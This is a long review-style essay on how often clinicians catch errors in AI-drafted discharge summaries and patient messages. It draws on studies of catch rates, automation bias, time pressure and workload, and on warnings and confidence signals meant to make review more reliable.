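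Studies that report a catch rate should also report a false-alarm rate, as Fox and colleagues argue. A reviewer who marks every sentence as doubtful will catch every hallucination but won't help anyone tell which sentences are wrong.

### How much gets through

The most often cited experiment on this question, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, tested AI-drafted replies to patients rather than summaries of records. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated drafts. Four drafts had serious faults: one misspelled a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

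*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, from the PcMED Project, reports that 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to address each error adequately. They did worst on the case of a child with ketoacidosis, where only five flagged the problem.

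The physicians could probably see most of what they needed to catch the errors. The misspelling was in the draft, and the warning signs were presumably in the patients' messages, since Medical Economics calls the child's signs "textbook". Only checking the vaccination advice clearly required knowledge that was not on the screen.

Fox and colleagues take this simulation as a sign that physicians, unlike software, catch omissions about as often as other errors, at a quarter to a third of each. Four drafts are weak evidence for that. The ketoacidosis reply also contained more than an omission, because it gave the parent a wrong account of the illness, which a physician could notice just by reading it. A hospital course that leaves out a drug allergy contains no such visible error, so people may miss omissions of that kind more often.

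Junior clinicians did worse than these physicians in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o produced for simulated encounters. Thirteen percent of them found none. The 15.8% is a poor estimate for discharge summaries because "medical information" is a broader category than AI summaries, and judging whether a statement about medicine is true takes different knowledge from judging whether it matches a patient's chart. Ashoo also notes that the result cannot be generalized to experienced attending physicians.

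The clinicians were also no better at catching errors when the clinical stakes were higher. Either they did not read the dangerous parts of the text more carefully than the harmless ones, or the extra care did not help.

The most direct evidence on AI summaries comes from a trial of real discharges, reported in an October 2026 medRxiv preprint that Yesil (2026) summarizes in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well.

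Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. 20 errors remained after review, and 16 of them were abbreviations. That is about one error for every three AI-drafted documents, counting only these two kinds.

The gap between 82% and 27% is too large to attribute to chance if the errors were independent, but they may not have been. If the model got the same abbreviation wrong every time, or one clinician never checked abbreviations, that could explain many of the 16. Unsupported additions may also be easier to catch because they put something in the draft that the clinician does not remember, whereas a wrong expansion appears where the clinician expects to see something. Clinicians may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions and left them because they did not matter, which a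 count of corrections would not show.

None of the 117 final records, with or without AI, had a discrepancy that assessors rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out a rate of about 5%, which would mean 1,000 records a year in a department that discharges 20,000 children. The result also doesn't show that review made the records safe. Yesil doesn't report how many unedited drafts contained a serious error, so there may have been none for clinicians to catch.

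Fox and colleagues collected two more published rates for omissions, which appear in the last two rows of this table.

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught or corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 primary care physicians | Four faulty replies among 18 | 25 to 35% of physicians for each fault |
| Junior clinicians | Hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o | 15.8% |
| Clinicians discharging children | Unsupported additions | 82% |
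| Clinicians discharging children | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |
| Clinicians with the source alongside | Omissions | 50.4% |
| 12 radiologists | Missing words detectable from the text itself | 42 to 92%, mean 61.8% |

The table does not support a single figure for how well clinicians catch errors. The kind of error matters, since the same department had both the highest catch rate for a single kind of error and one of the lowest. Fox and colleagues consider the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound for omissions, and a clinician with the source open beside the draft is better placed than many who sign AI summaries. Unless a hospital has its own evidence, I would not expect it to catch a larger share of omissions.

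### Whether AI drafts are harder to check than a colleague's

Physicians' own drafts contain errors too, so the catch rates above would be easier to interpret alongside a comparison with those drafts. Small and colleagues came closest to making one, at NYU Langone Health in New York. They took 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days, and compared two summaries of each hospital course, one written by the patient's clinicians and one generated by Epic's tool, which then used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

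Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without being told who or what had written them. They had ten minutes with the patient's record and then three minutes to improve each version. Eight senior hospital physicians, also blinded, spent ten minutes with the record before comparing the edited pairs. Two of them judged each pair, giving 200 comparisons.

Residents changed an average of 31.5% of the AI version and 44.8% of the physicians' version. In 129 of the 200 comparisons, the senior physicians saw no difference in invented or erroneous content between the edited versions. They judged that the physician version had less of it in 52 comparisons and that the AI version had less in 19, though the difference was usually slight. They rated the edited AI versions as more complete, and overall quality was about equal.

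Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* presents the extra errors as a case of automation bias. In it, Small, the paper's lead author, warns that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The paper itself is more cautious and lists automation bias as one possible cause, along with the model's training data, the prompt and the study design.

The caution is justified because nobody counted the errors before the residents started editing, so the AI drafts may have had more to begin with. In the San Francisco comparison described earlier, unedited AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors and physicians' narratives 1.82. If an editor caught half the errors in each, about 1.5 would remain in the AI version and 0.9 in the physician's. The editor would have to catch about 69% of the AI's errors to bring both down to 0.9. An AI draft can therefore end up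 with more errors even if the reviewer is just as careful with it. Whether the extra errors come from the draft or the review makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for deciding which to fix.

The result is also somewhat dated. Models at the time could not process the record of a whole admission, so the tool summarized summaries, which often muddled the order of events. The senior physicians attributed many of the errors to this and to awkward wording. Newer models do not need this workaround.

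Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that having ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have made it harder for the residents to spot subtle errors. A doctor who has looked after the patient all week would probably do better. The senior physicians also had ten minutes, so they may have missed errors too.

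Other trials compare reviewed AI drafts with documents that clinicians write from scratch. They can show whether the reviewed drafts are better, but not how many errors reviewers catch. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians in an eye department in Kyoto prepared discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had made by extracting information from the record into a template. The edited drafts were better than the other physicians' documents in most areas of quality, and the unedited AI drafts had the lowest quality.

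The physicians in Kyoto improved the drafts, but the quality ratings covered language and conciseness as well as accuracy, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with errors. Two of the five assessors had also written the simulated records.

Editing can make an AI draft less complete. At a large hospital in South Korea, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, both manually and by editing AI drafts. The edited notes scored higher for correctness than the manual ones (4.38 vs. 4.20 out of 5), according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. But they scored lower for completeness than the unedited AI drafts (4.23 vs. 4.34), apparently because the physicians had cut some material that the raters thought belonged there.

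None of these studies gave clinicians the same errors in both AI-written and human-written drafts, so it is still unknown whether errors are harder to spot in AI-written ones.

### What the number of edits shows

Researchers often measure review by how much clinicians change the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that edit distance and message length were common measures. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) calls edit distance a superficial measure.

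Levenshtein distance, the usual form of edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. Small and colleagues divided it by the length of the longer version to get their percentages. The AI drafts at NYU Langone were about 2,000 characters long, and residents made about 617 character changes to each. If a draft gave a dose as 50 mg when the record had 5 mg, deleting the zero would take one change, or 0.05% of the text. A resident who made only that correction would appear to have reviewed the draft far less thoroughly than one who left the dose wrong but rewrote every second sentence for style.

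Small and colleagues also used a language model trained on clinical notes to estimate how much editing had changed each text's meaning. The change averaged 2.4% for AI drafts and 4.9% for physicians' drafts. This measure is better than counting characters, but a single wrong dose in a text of nearly 300 words would probably still barely affect the score. Small and colleagues call for more research on how much editing is clinically significant.

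A low edit count is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the draft was good, or that nobody read it.

A high edit rate does not show that clinicians checked the drafts carefully. In the trial of children's discharges, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors remained. The patient-message simulation shows this more clearly. For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35 to 45%) sent it with no edits, while 13 to 15 left the fault in place, so between four and eight must have edited the reply and still sent it with the fault.

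Counting edits also misses the drafts that clinicians reject, even though rejecting a bad draft is a good way to deal with its errors. TechTarget describes a pilot in which an AI system called MedAgentBrief sent physicians draft hospital courses every night. The physicians could choose whether to use the drafts, and they used them in 57% of cases.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians tend to use the AI drafts with fewer errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* reports that an automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors in each draft reply that clinicians had used, against a comparison figure of 0.69. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts concerned clinical reasoning, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care or leaving out advice on when to seek help. The researchers had expected this because they thought clinicians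 would reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle ones. The results depend on how well the checker recognizes each kind of error.

A useful audit would compare the source, the draft and the version the clinician signed, to count the errors that survived and any that the clinician introduced while editing. Edit distance is probably so popular because it takes far less work to calculate.

### Why reviewers miss errors

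A reviewer may miss an error because they trust the tool and do not check, because they don't know enough medicine to see that the statement is wrong, because they cannot access the source, or because they have no time. These causes need different remedies, and the studies do not distinguish them well.

Lack of access to the source is the easiest explanation for the missed errors to discount. The residents at NYU Langone had ten minutes with each patient's record. The clinicians discharging children worked in the department that had just treated them, and someone who knows the local shorthand can recognize a wrongly expanded abbreviation without opening the record. In the message simulation, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed a misspelled drug name, which they could have caught without the record. But none of these researchers varied access to the source, so we cannot say how much worse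 reviewers would do without it.

Lack of knowledge is harder to judge as an explanation for missed errors, because Biro's team had no group that answered the patients' messages unaided. It seems unlikely that 15 of 20 primary care physicians would fail to recognize textbook ketoacidosis in a child, but nobody can say how many of the 15 were misled by the draft. Lack of knowledge is a more likely explanation for the junior clinicians, who may not have known that some of GPT-4o's statements were false.

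None of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others, so the effect of time on how many errors they catch is unknown. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their limits of ten and three minutes may have been too short and let more errors through. The limits were the same for both kinds of draft, so time pressure alone could explain a difference between them only if it affects the checking of AI prose more.

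Commentators on these studies mostly blame clinicians' trust in the AI for missed errors, with little evidence. In the message simulation, 18 of the 20 physicians said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought its drafts were safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had missed at least one fault. With so little variation in either trust or misses, the ratings cannot show that trust led physicians to miss faults. Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias, confirmation bias, fatigue, and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the draft's seems plausible as possible causes. They also suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. These hypotheses are all reasonable, but the simulation did not test them against each other.

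The NYU pilot provides slightly better evidence on this point because its residents did not know which draft came from the AI. If the blinding worked, deference to a machine cannot explain why more errors remained in the AI versions. The blinding may have been incomplete, since people can often recognize a model's style. The residents might also have trusted fluent prose regardless of who they thought wrote it, in which case labeling the drafts would not remove that trust.

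The junior clinicians did not catch more errors when a mistake would be dangerous. They should have if they had been missing errors mainly to save effort, so the finding weakly suggests that they instead did not know or did not notice that something was wrong. But no real patient was at risk, and people may respond differently to simulated danger.

One experiment could separate the four causes. Researchers would plant the same errors in the same discharge summary and tell half of the clinicians that an AI wrote it and the other half that a colleague did. They would also randomize whether clinicians could consult the patient's record and how much time they had. Afterwards, they would ask about each planted error directly, such as whether nitrofurantoin is suitable for a patient with poor kidney function. If a clinician answers correctly but left the drug in the summary, they had the knowledge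 but did not apply it. A clinician who answers wrongly would probably have missed the error whoever wrote the draft.

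## Workload, time pressure and attention

Clinicians would probably catch more errors in AI drafts if they had more time, but "lack of time" covers several problems. A doctor may have to decide within seconds, do two jobs at once, or review the fortieth document of the day. Even a doctor with a free hour may skip a check that takes thirty minutes.

### Four kinds of pressure

An emergency physician who has a minute to make a single decision, such as choosing a treatment, may read only the AI summary. In theory, time pressure takes up mental capacity that the physician would otherwise use to question the summary. It could also strengthen anchoring, because a physician who starts from the AI's answer has less time to adjust it.

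Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. A ward doctor, for example, may be checking an AI-drafted discharge summary while answering a nurse's questions and waiting for the laboratory to call. The nurse needs an answer, but the draft already looks finished, so it is tempting to neglect the draft. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it.

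Even without interruptions or deadlines, a doctor is tired by late afternoon and has read a long run of drafts that were fine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. The paper describes these conditions together, so it doesn't show how much tiredness matters by itself.

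The effort needed to verify a summary depends on the summary and the patient record, not on how much time the clinician has. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies in which people could check the automation and could also do the task by hand. Most human-machine interaction researchers had believed that automation bias occurs only when people multitask. The review also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the output was complex to verify. However, only six of the studies were in healthcare, and few tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

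Even with a quiet room and a whole morning, a doctor would have to read hundreds of notes to confirm that a summary had left nothing out.

### Why rare errors are harder to notice

AHRQ, the US government agency for healthcare quality research, warns that if an AI tool rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few it does make.

Suppose a doctor signs ten AI summaries a day and checks each one thoroughly. If one summary in five contains a serious error, the doctor finds two errors a day, and the checking is clearly worthwhile. If the rate is one in 200, the doctor finds one error every 20 working days. After several weeks of finding nothing, most people would understandably start to skim, and would still be skimming when the next error came. Expecting a dose to be right may also keep the doctor from noticing a wrong one, even while looking at it.

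A more accurate tool can be safer overall even if reviewers become less watchful. If 20 drafts in 100 contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of them, eight errors get through. If a better tool makes two errors in 100 drafts and reviewers catch only 10%, about two get through. In this example, the better tool could let more errors through only if reviewers had been catching more than 90% of errors before, and most published catch rates are far lower.

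However, the calculation treats all errors alike. If the better tool removes mostly harmless errors and leaves dangerous ones as common as before, reviewers could become less watchful and miss more of the dangerous ones.

There is little direct evidence on how the rarity of errors affects clinicians' review of AI summaries. The patient-message simulation could not test this because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts. The Dutch residents were no more trusting after four correct suggestions, but a physician might read hundreds of good drafts before seeing a bad one. A proper test would run for weeks and give some clinicians drafts with frequent errors and others drafts with rare errors.

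### A ten-second limit in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues also tested a time limit in their experiment on estimating tumor cells. Participants assessed 20 images, first without the image-analysis AI and then with it, and in each round half of the images had a ten-second countdown. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The AI gave advice rather than summaries and was not a language model. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

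The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for one kind of DNA test. A harmful reversal occurred when a participant's estimate was correct without AI but moved to the wrong side of 25% after they saw an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
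| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful reversals | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversals (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Regression weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Regression weight of the participant's earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Normalized weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |

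Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for both claims is weak. With 19 reversals in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference of about four percentage points in either direction, which is large relative to a rate of 7%. The researchers also did not test whether the difference in error size was significant. Errors varied so much (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points) that chance could explain an 8-point difference between two groups of 19.

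There is better evidence that the AI had more influence under the time limit, because the difference in the normalized weight of advice was statistically significant (p = 0.017). The regression weights also suggest this, but they come from separate models, and the researchers did not test the difference between them.

The AI's greater influence under the time limit was not necessarily a sign of more bias. Participants working alone were less accurate when they had to hurry, so they had good reason to give the AI more weight. If the AI and the participants were equally accurate without the limit and made independent errors, the best weight for the AI's estimate would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56 under the limit, which is close to the increase that the researchers observed. On average, relying on the AI may have protected participants from the effects of hurry. The time limit added 1.7 points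 to their error when they worked alone and only 0.5 when they had the AI, though this difference was not significant. Relying more on the AI becomes dangerous when the AI is wrong, and a clinician in a hurry has less chance of detecting its errors.

The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average. But at the 25% threshold, the one point where an estimate would change what happens next, it prompted more harmful reversals (38) than corrections (29).

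More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The normalized weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, so it was about 0.18 lower for participants with over 15 years in the field than for those with less than five. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

Rosbach and colleagues used a countdown to create time pressure, but they point out that pathologists normally hurry because of the number of specimens waiting. Their experiment therefore shows little about how pathologists assess the last specimen of a long day.

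### Experiments that disagree

Earlier experiments outside medicine, reviewed by Rosbach and colleagues, found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rice's team (2008) found that people depended more on automation when time was short, and Rastogi's team (2022) found that people using an AI to predict students' performance adjusted less from its answer when they had less time. But Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that time pressure reduced reliance, and Zong and Guo (2022) found that it had no effect on anchoring in consumers' price judgments.

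One possible reason for the disagreement is that considering advice also takes time. If the evidence is already on the screen, someone in a hurry may find it quicker to ignore the advice and judge the evidence directly. But an AI summary is usually much shorter than the record, so ignoring the summary and reading the record takes longer. Time pressure is therefore more likely to increase reliance on summaries than on many other tools, but this is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

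David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University tested the effects of interruptions and task complexity in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients, each of whom had one dangerous medicine on their list. In some cases a simulated alert system identified the dangerous medicine, in others the alerts were off, and in the rest the system missed the danger and warned against a safe medicine instead. The students could check any medicine in a built-in reference. The alerts did not come from a language model.

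Simple cases had three medicines and complex ones had eight. In the interrupted cases, the students had to stop and calculate a dose while they were looking up a drug.

| Type of case | Missed the dangerous drug, alerts off | Missed it, faulty alerts | Withheld a safe drug after a false alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
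| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

The faulty alerts made the students much worse in all three types of case, but neither interruptions nor complexity made a significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that automation bias is mainly a problem of overload. But one short interruption is mild compared with the demands of a busy ward, and the researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so they could have missed a moderate effect of interruptions.

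*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, examined how the students checked in the uninterrupted cases. When they opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time in it with the alerts off, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who missed the dangerous drug spent less of their time checking. The paper concludes that less checking very likely caused more errors. This is plausible, but nobody assigned students to check more or less, and those who checked more may also have been more careful or better informed.

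Students also spent less time checking each medicine when there were more to check. They took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds over a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds over a complex one, but the share of that time spent in the reference fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. Very roughly, that is 18 seconds of checking per medicine in the simple cases and 8 in the complex ones. They still missed no more errors in the complex cases, perhaps because they chose sensibly which medicines to look up. Looking up the right medicine was often not enough to catch the error. With faulty alerts, 46% missed the danger despite having opened the reference that described it, compared with 35% when the alerts were off.

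Another analysis of the experiment found that students who missed the dangerous drug had experienced less cognitive load (mental effort) than those who caught it. If overload had caused the errors, the students who missed the drug should have experienced more load. Those who caught it probably worked harder because they were checking. But Lyell and Coiera's review links automation bias with higher cognitive load and suggests reducing that load. Both findings can hold if people avoid checks that take a lot of effort, and those who check anyway feel the strain. A clinician who reports feeling less burdened could therefore be checking less.

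None of these experiments varied the pressure on clinicians reviewing an AI summary. The pathologists could see the whole image, and the students were responding to alerts about single drugs. The evidence is strongest for the effect of verification effort. It comes from Lyell and Coiera's review, the students' behavior, and the annotation experiment in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra work. The claim that tiredness or a heavy caseload makes clinicians miss more errors in AI summaries is reasonable, but it rests on theory and on evidence from other kinds of work.

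### What checking costs in minutes

Hospitals introduce AI summaries partly to reduce clinicians' workload, but AHRQ points out that clinicians may have to review the summaries less carefully to get that benefit. How serious this problem is depends on how long it takes to check a summary compared with writing one.

In Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), April Liang, a hospital physician and one of the researchers who tested a summary tool there, estimates that she needs 15 to 30 minutes to write a discharge summary. Suppose a physician needs 20 minutes to write one, or two minutes to skim an AI draft and three to edit it. Suppose also that the draft contains 60 factual statements, the average in the Mount Sinai evaluation, and that finding the source of each one takes 20 seconds.

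| What the physician does | Total time | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the summary without AI | 20 minutes | None |
| Skims and edits the AI draft | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Also checks the 15 riskiest statements | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Also checks all 60 statements | 25 minutes | 5 minutes lost |

Checking 45 statements would take the physician as long as writing the summary. If reading the record for omissions took another 10 minutes, full verification would take 15 minutes longer than writing from scratch. A physician who writes the summary has to read much of the record anyway, so the 20 minutes of writing include a review of the case.

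All of these figures except Liang's estimate and the number of statements are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the draft linked every statement to its source, so that each check took 5 seconds, checking all 60 would take 5 minutes and the physician would save 10 minutes. A physician who knows the patient well could also skip many of the checks.

That familiarity may depend on who writes the notes. AHRQ describes the "generation effect", in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. Clinicians who let software write their visit notes may therefore remember less about their patients and be less able to spot an error without opening the record. AHRQ raises this as a possibility and does not cite a test of it with AI notes.

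In a small trial in a Kyoto eye department, Takayama and colleagues found that physicians who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds faster than those who wrote them from scratch, who took around seven and a half minutes. For referrals, editing AI drafts took about 53 seconds longer than writing from scratch, which took less than three minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

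Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals vary more in style, so physicians had more to rewrite in a draft based on a rigid template. The order of the tasks may also have contributed. Everyone wrote the summary first, so they already knew the case when they reached the referral and could write it quickly. A draft saves little time on a short document about a familiar patient, and it still takes time to read.

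### Editing replies to patients

Replies to portal messages are usually short. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a July 2026 study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers used a tool they had developed with healthcare professionals to compare AI-generated replies with what clinicians would write. They tested the portal's own AI and other models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The AI replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions, or contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

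In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The portal's AI drafted a reply saying that the medicine might require changes to her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The edit was short, but the physician had to think through the patient's problem from the beginning to see that it was necessary, and a draft saves none of that time.

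The researchers conclude that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than they would have spent writing it. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks changing 75% of a draft may take more time and energy than starting again, and guesses that the benefit is substantial only when less than 30% has to be changed. The residents in Small and colleagues' study changed slightly more than 30%, though they were editing hospital courses, which are much longer than replies.

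Burdick's thresholds are estimates because the study measured how much text physicians would have to change, not how long the editing would take. The team plans to measure editing time next.

In one study, adapting the AI to how individual physicians communicate improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. The accuracy gain suggests that the drafts were better, in which case less editing is good. But physicians have to read awkward sentences to rewrite them, and they may pay less attention to a draft that already sounds like their own writing, so any errors left in it could be harder to catch. The study did not examine this.

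### The Stanford pilot

The most detailed evidence on time and workload in routine care comes from Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief, which François Grolleau's team published in May 2026. For ten weeks in 2025, the system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital-course summaries overnight for a 24-bed unit. The unit's 11 physicians used text from these drafts in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

The record software logged a median of 10.7 minutes of work on each discharge summary before the pilot and 7.8 minutes during it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only seven of the physicians had data from before the pilot, and five of them became faster.

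The physicians thought they had saved much more. About two-thirds reported saving time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. That is more than the total time the software had logged per summary before the pilot. The physicians may have been partly right, because the logs covered time spent in the discharge summary and could have missed time saved on reading the rest of the record. The researchers' explanation is that revising and checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one.

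epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians' average exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 during a pilot of the summaries. This moved the average below 1.33, the usual cutoff for clinically significant burnout. But the pilot had no control group, and the physicians knew they were trying a tool meant to help them. Of the ten who answered the survey, two became more exhausted and three reported a higher cognitive load.

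Lower exhaustion is valuable in itself, but it does not show that the physicians were still checking carefully. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI's advice, they felt less burdened and more confident even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

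Physicians gave feedback on 100 of the Stanford drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, though they rated 88 as having no potential for harm. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. The researchers were reassured that physicians could identify the omissions on review. But the physicians supplied the list of omissions, so it could only include the ones they had noticed. The researchers did not count the errors that remained in the signed summaries.

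The researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients. The pilot did not test this, but a hospital that relied on perceived rather than logged savings could overestimate the time saved. Four discharges a day would free about 12 minutes at the logged rate, while a manager who relied on the physicians' impression of at least 10 minutes per discharge would expect 40 or more.

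The physician in the worked example would have a similar problem. Reviewing four discharge drafts takes 40 minutes in total if the physician checks the 15 riskiest statements in each. If the hospital sees that skimming and editing a draft takes only five minutes, it might assign eight discharges in the same 40 minutes. The physician would then have to work late or stop checking.

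## Measures meant to make review more reliable

Hospitals can try to improve review by warning clinicians about errors, marking doubtful statements, making the source easier to open, or changing who judges first. With AI summaries, researchers have tried source links, automated checking and audits. The evidence for the other measures comes from studies of AI advice or simpler tasks. Even the studies of summaries do not show how much any one measure raises the share of errors reviewers catch.

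Such measures are needed even when documentation improves. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that documentation quality improved when clinicians worked with language models, but factual error rates stayed at about 26 to 36%.

### Training and general warnings

Training and warnings lower clinicians' expectations of the tool, which should make them check its output more. Both are inexpensive, but physicians in Qazi's study in Lahore were still misled by planted errors after 20 hours of training. This may be because a colleague's mistake would also have misled them, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu suggest.

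*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) is the most informative recent test of warnings, though it involved no clinicians. It reports three experiments, one with 175 university students and two with people recruited online (198 in one and 243 in the other). Participants imagined that they were clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labeled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always those with one particular mix of colors.

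| Experiment | Warning | Misleading samples misclassified with warning | Without warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating a tool's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment gives this little support, since the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was far from significant. The general warning helped in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third, for no obvious reason. Pooled across those two experiments, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. People in the third experiment who had no AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples, so the warning removed a small part of the harm at best.

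The unwarned students in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, but they still made the most errors. A reviewer can know how often a tool fails without knowing which of its statements are wrong.

Warned participants did as well as the others when the AI was right, so the warnings did no visible harm here. But these participants lost nothing by ignoring the AI because they could do the task almost perfectly alone. A warning would probably have done more harm than good for the dermatologists in Küper's study, who already rejected 90% of the advice that would have corrected them.

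Experiencing AI errors may work better than reading a notice about them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which clinicians receive deliberately wrong AI recommendations. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes early on followed it less afterwards, though a bad first impression can also discourage people from using a useful tool.

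### Signals on individual cases

Attaching a signal to individual recommendations could help physicians decide which ones to check most carefully. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of them. Physicians chose when to consult the recommendations, and blinded reviewers scored their reasoning.

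The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, to set expectations, and a numeric rating and traffic light specific to each case. To produce the rating and the light, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

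Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a change to the screen can reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. By comparison, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the group's earlier trial, although that trial used a different model.

An average over six cases does not show which cases produced the gain. Physicians could have gained 15 points on the three faulty cases and nothing on the others, or gained 20 on the faulty cases and lost 5 on the correct ones because a warning led them to reject good advice. The trial also presented the two cues together, so it cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy statement.

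The downside of such a signal depends on how often it warns about correct advice. Under the trial's rule, a single model that is 99% confident is enough to prevent a green light. In routine use, orange could become so common that physicians stop noticing it.

### When the checking models share the error

If three checking models each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they fail on the same cases, all three miss it in 20%, and the second and third models add nothing. When all three miss an error, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong statement and has more reason to accept it than if there were no light.

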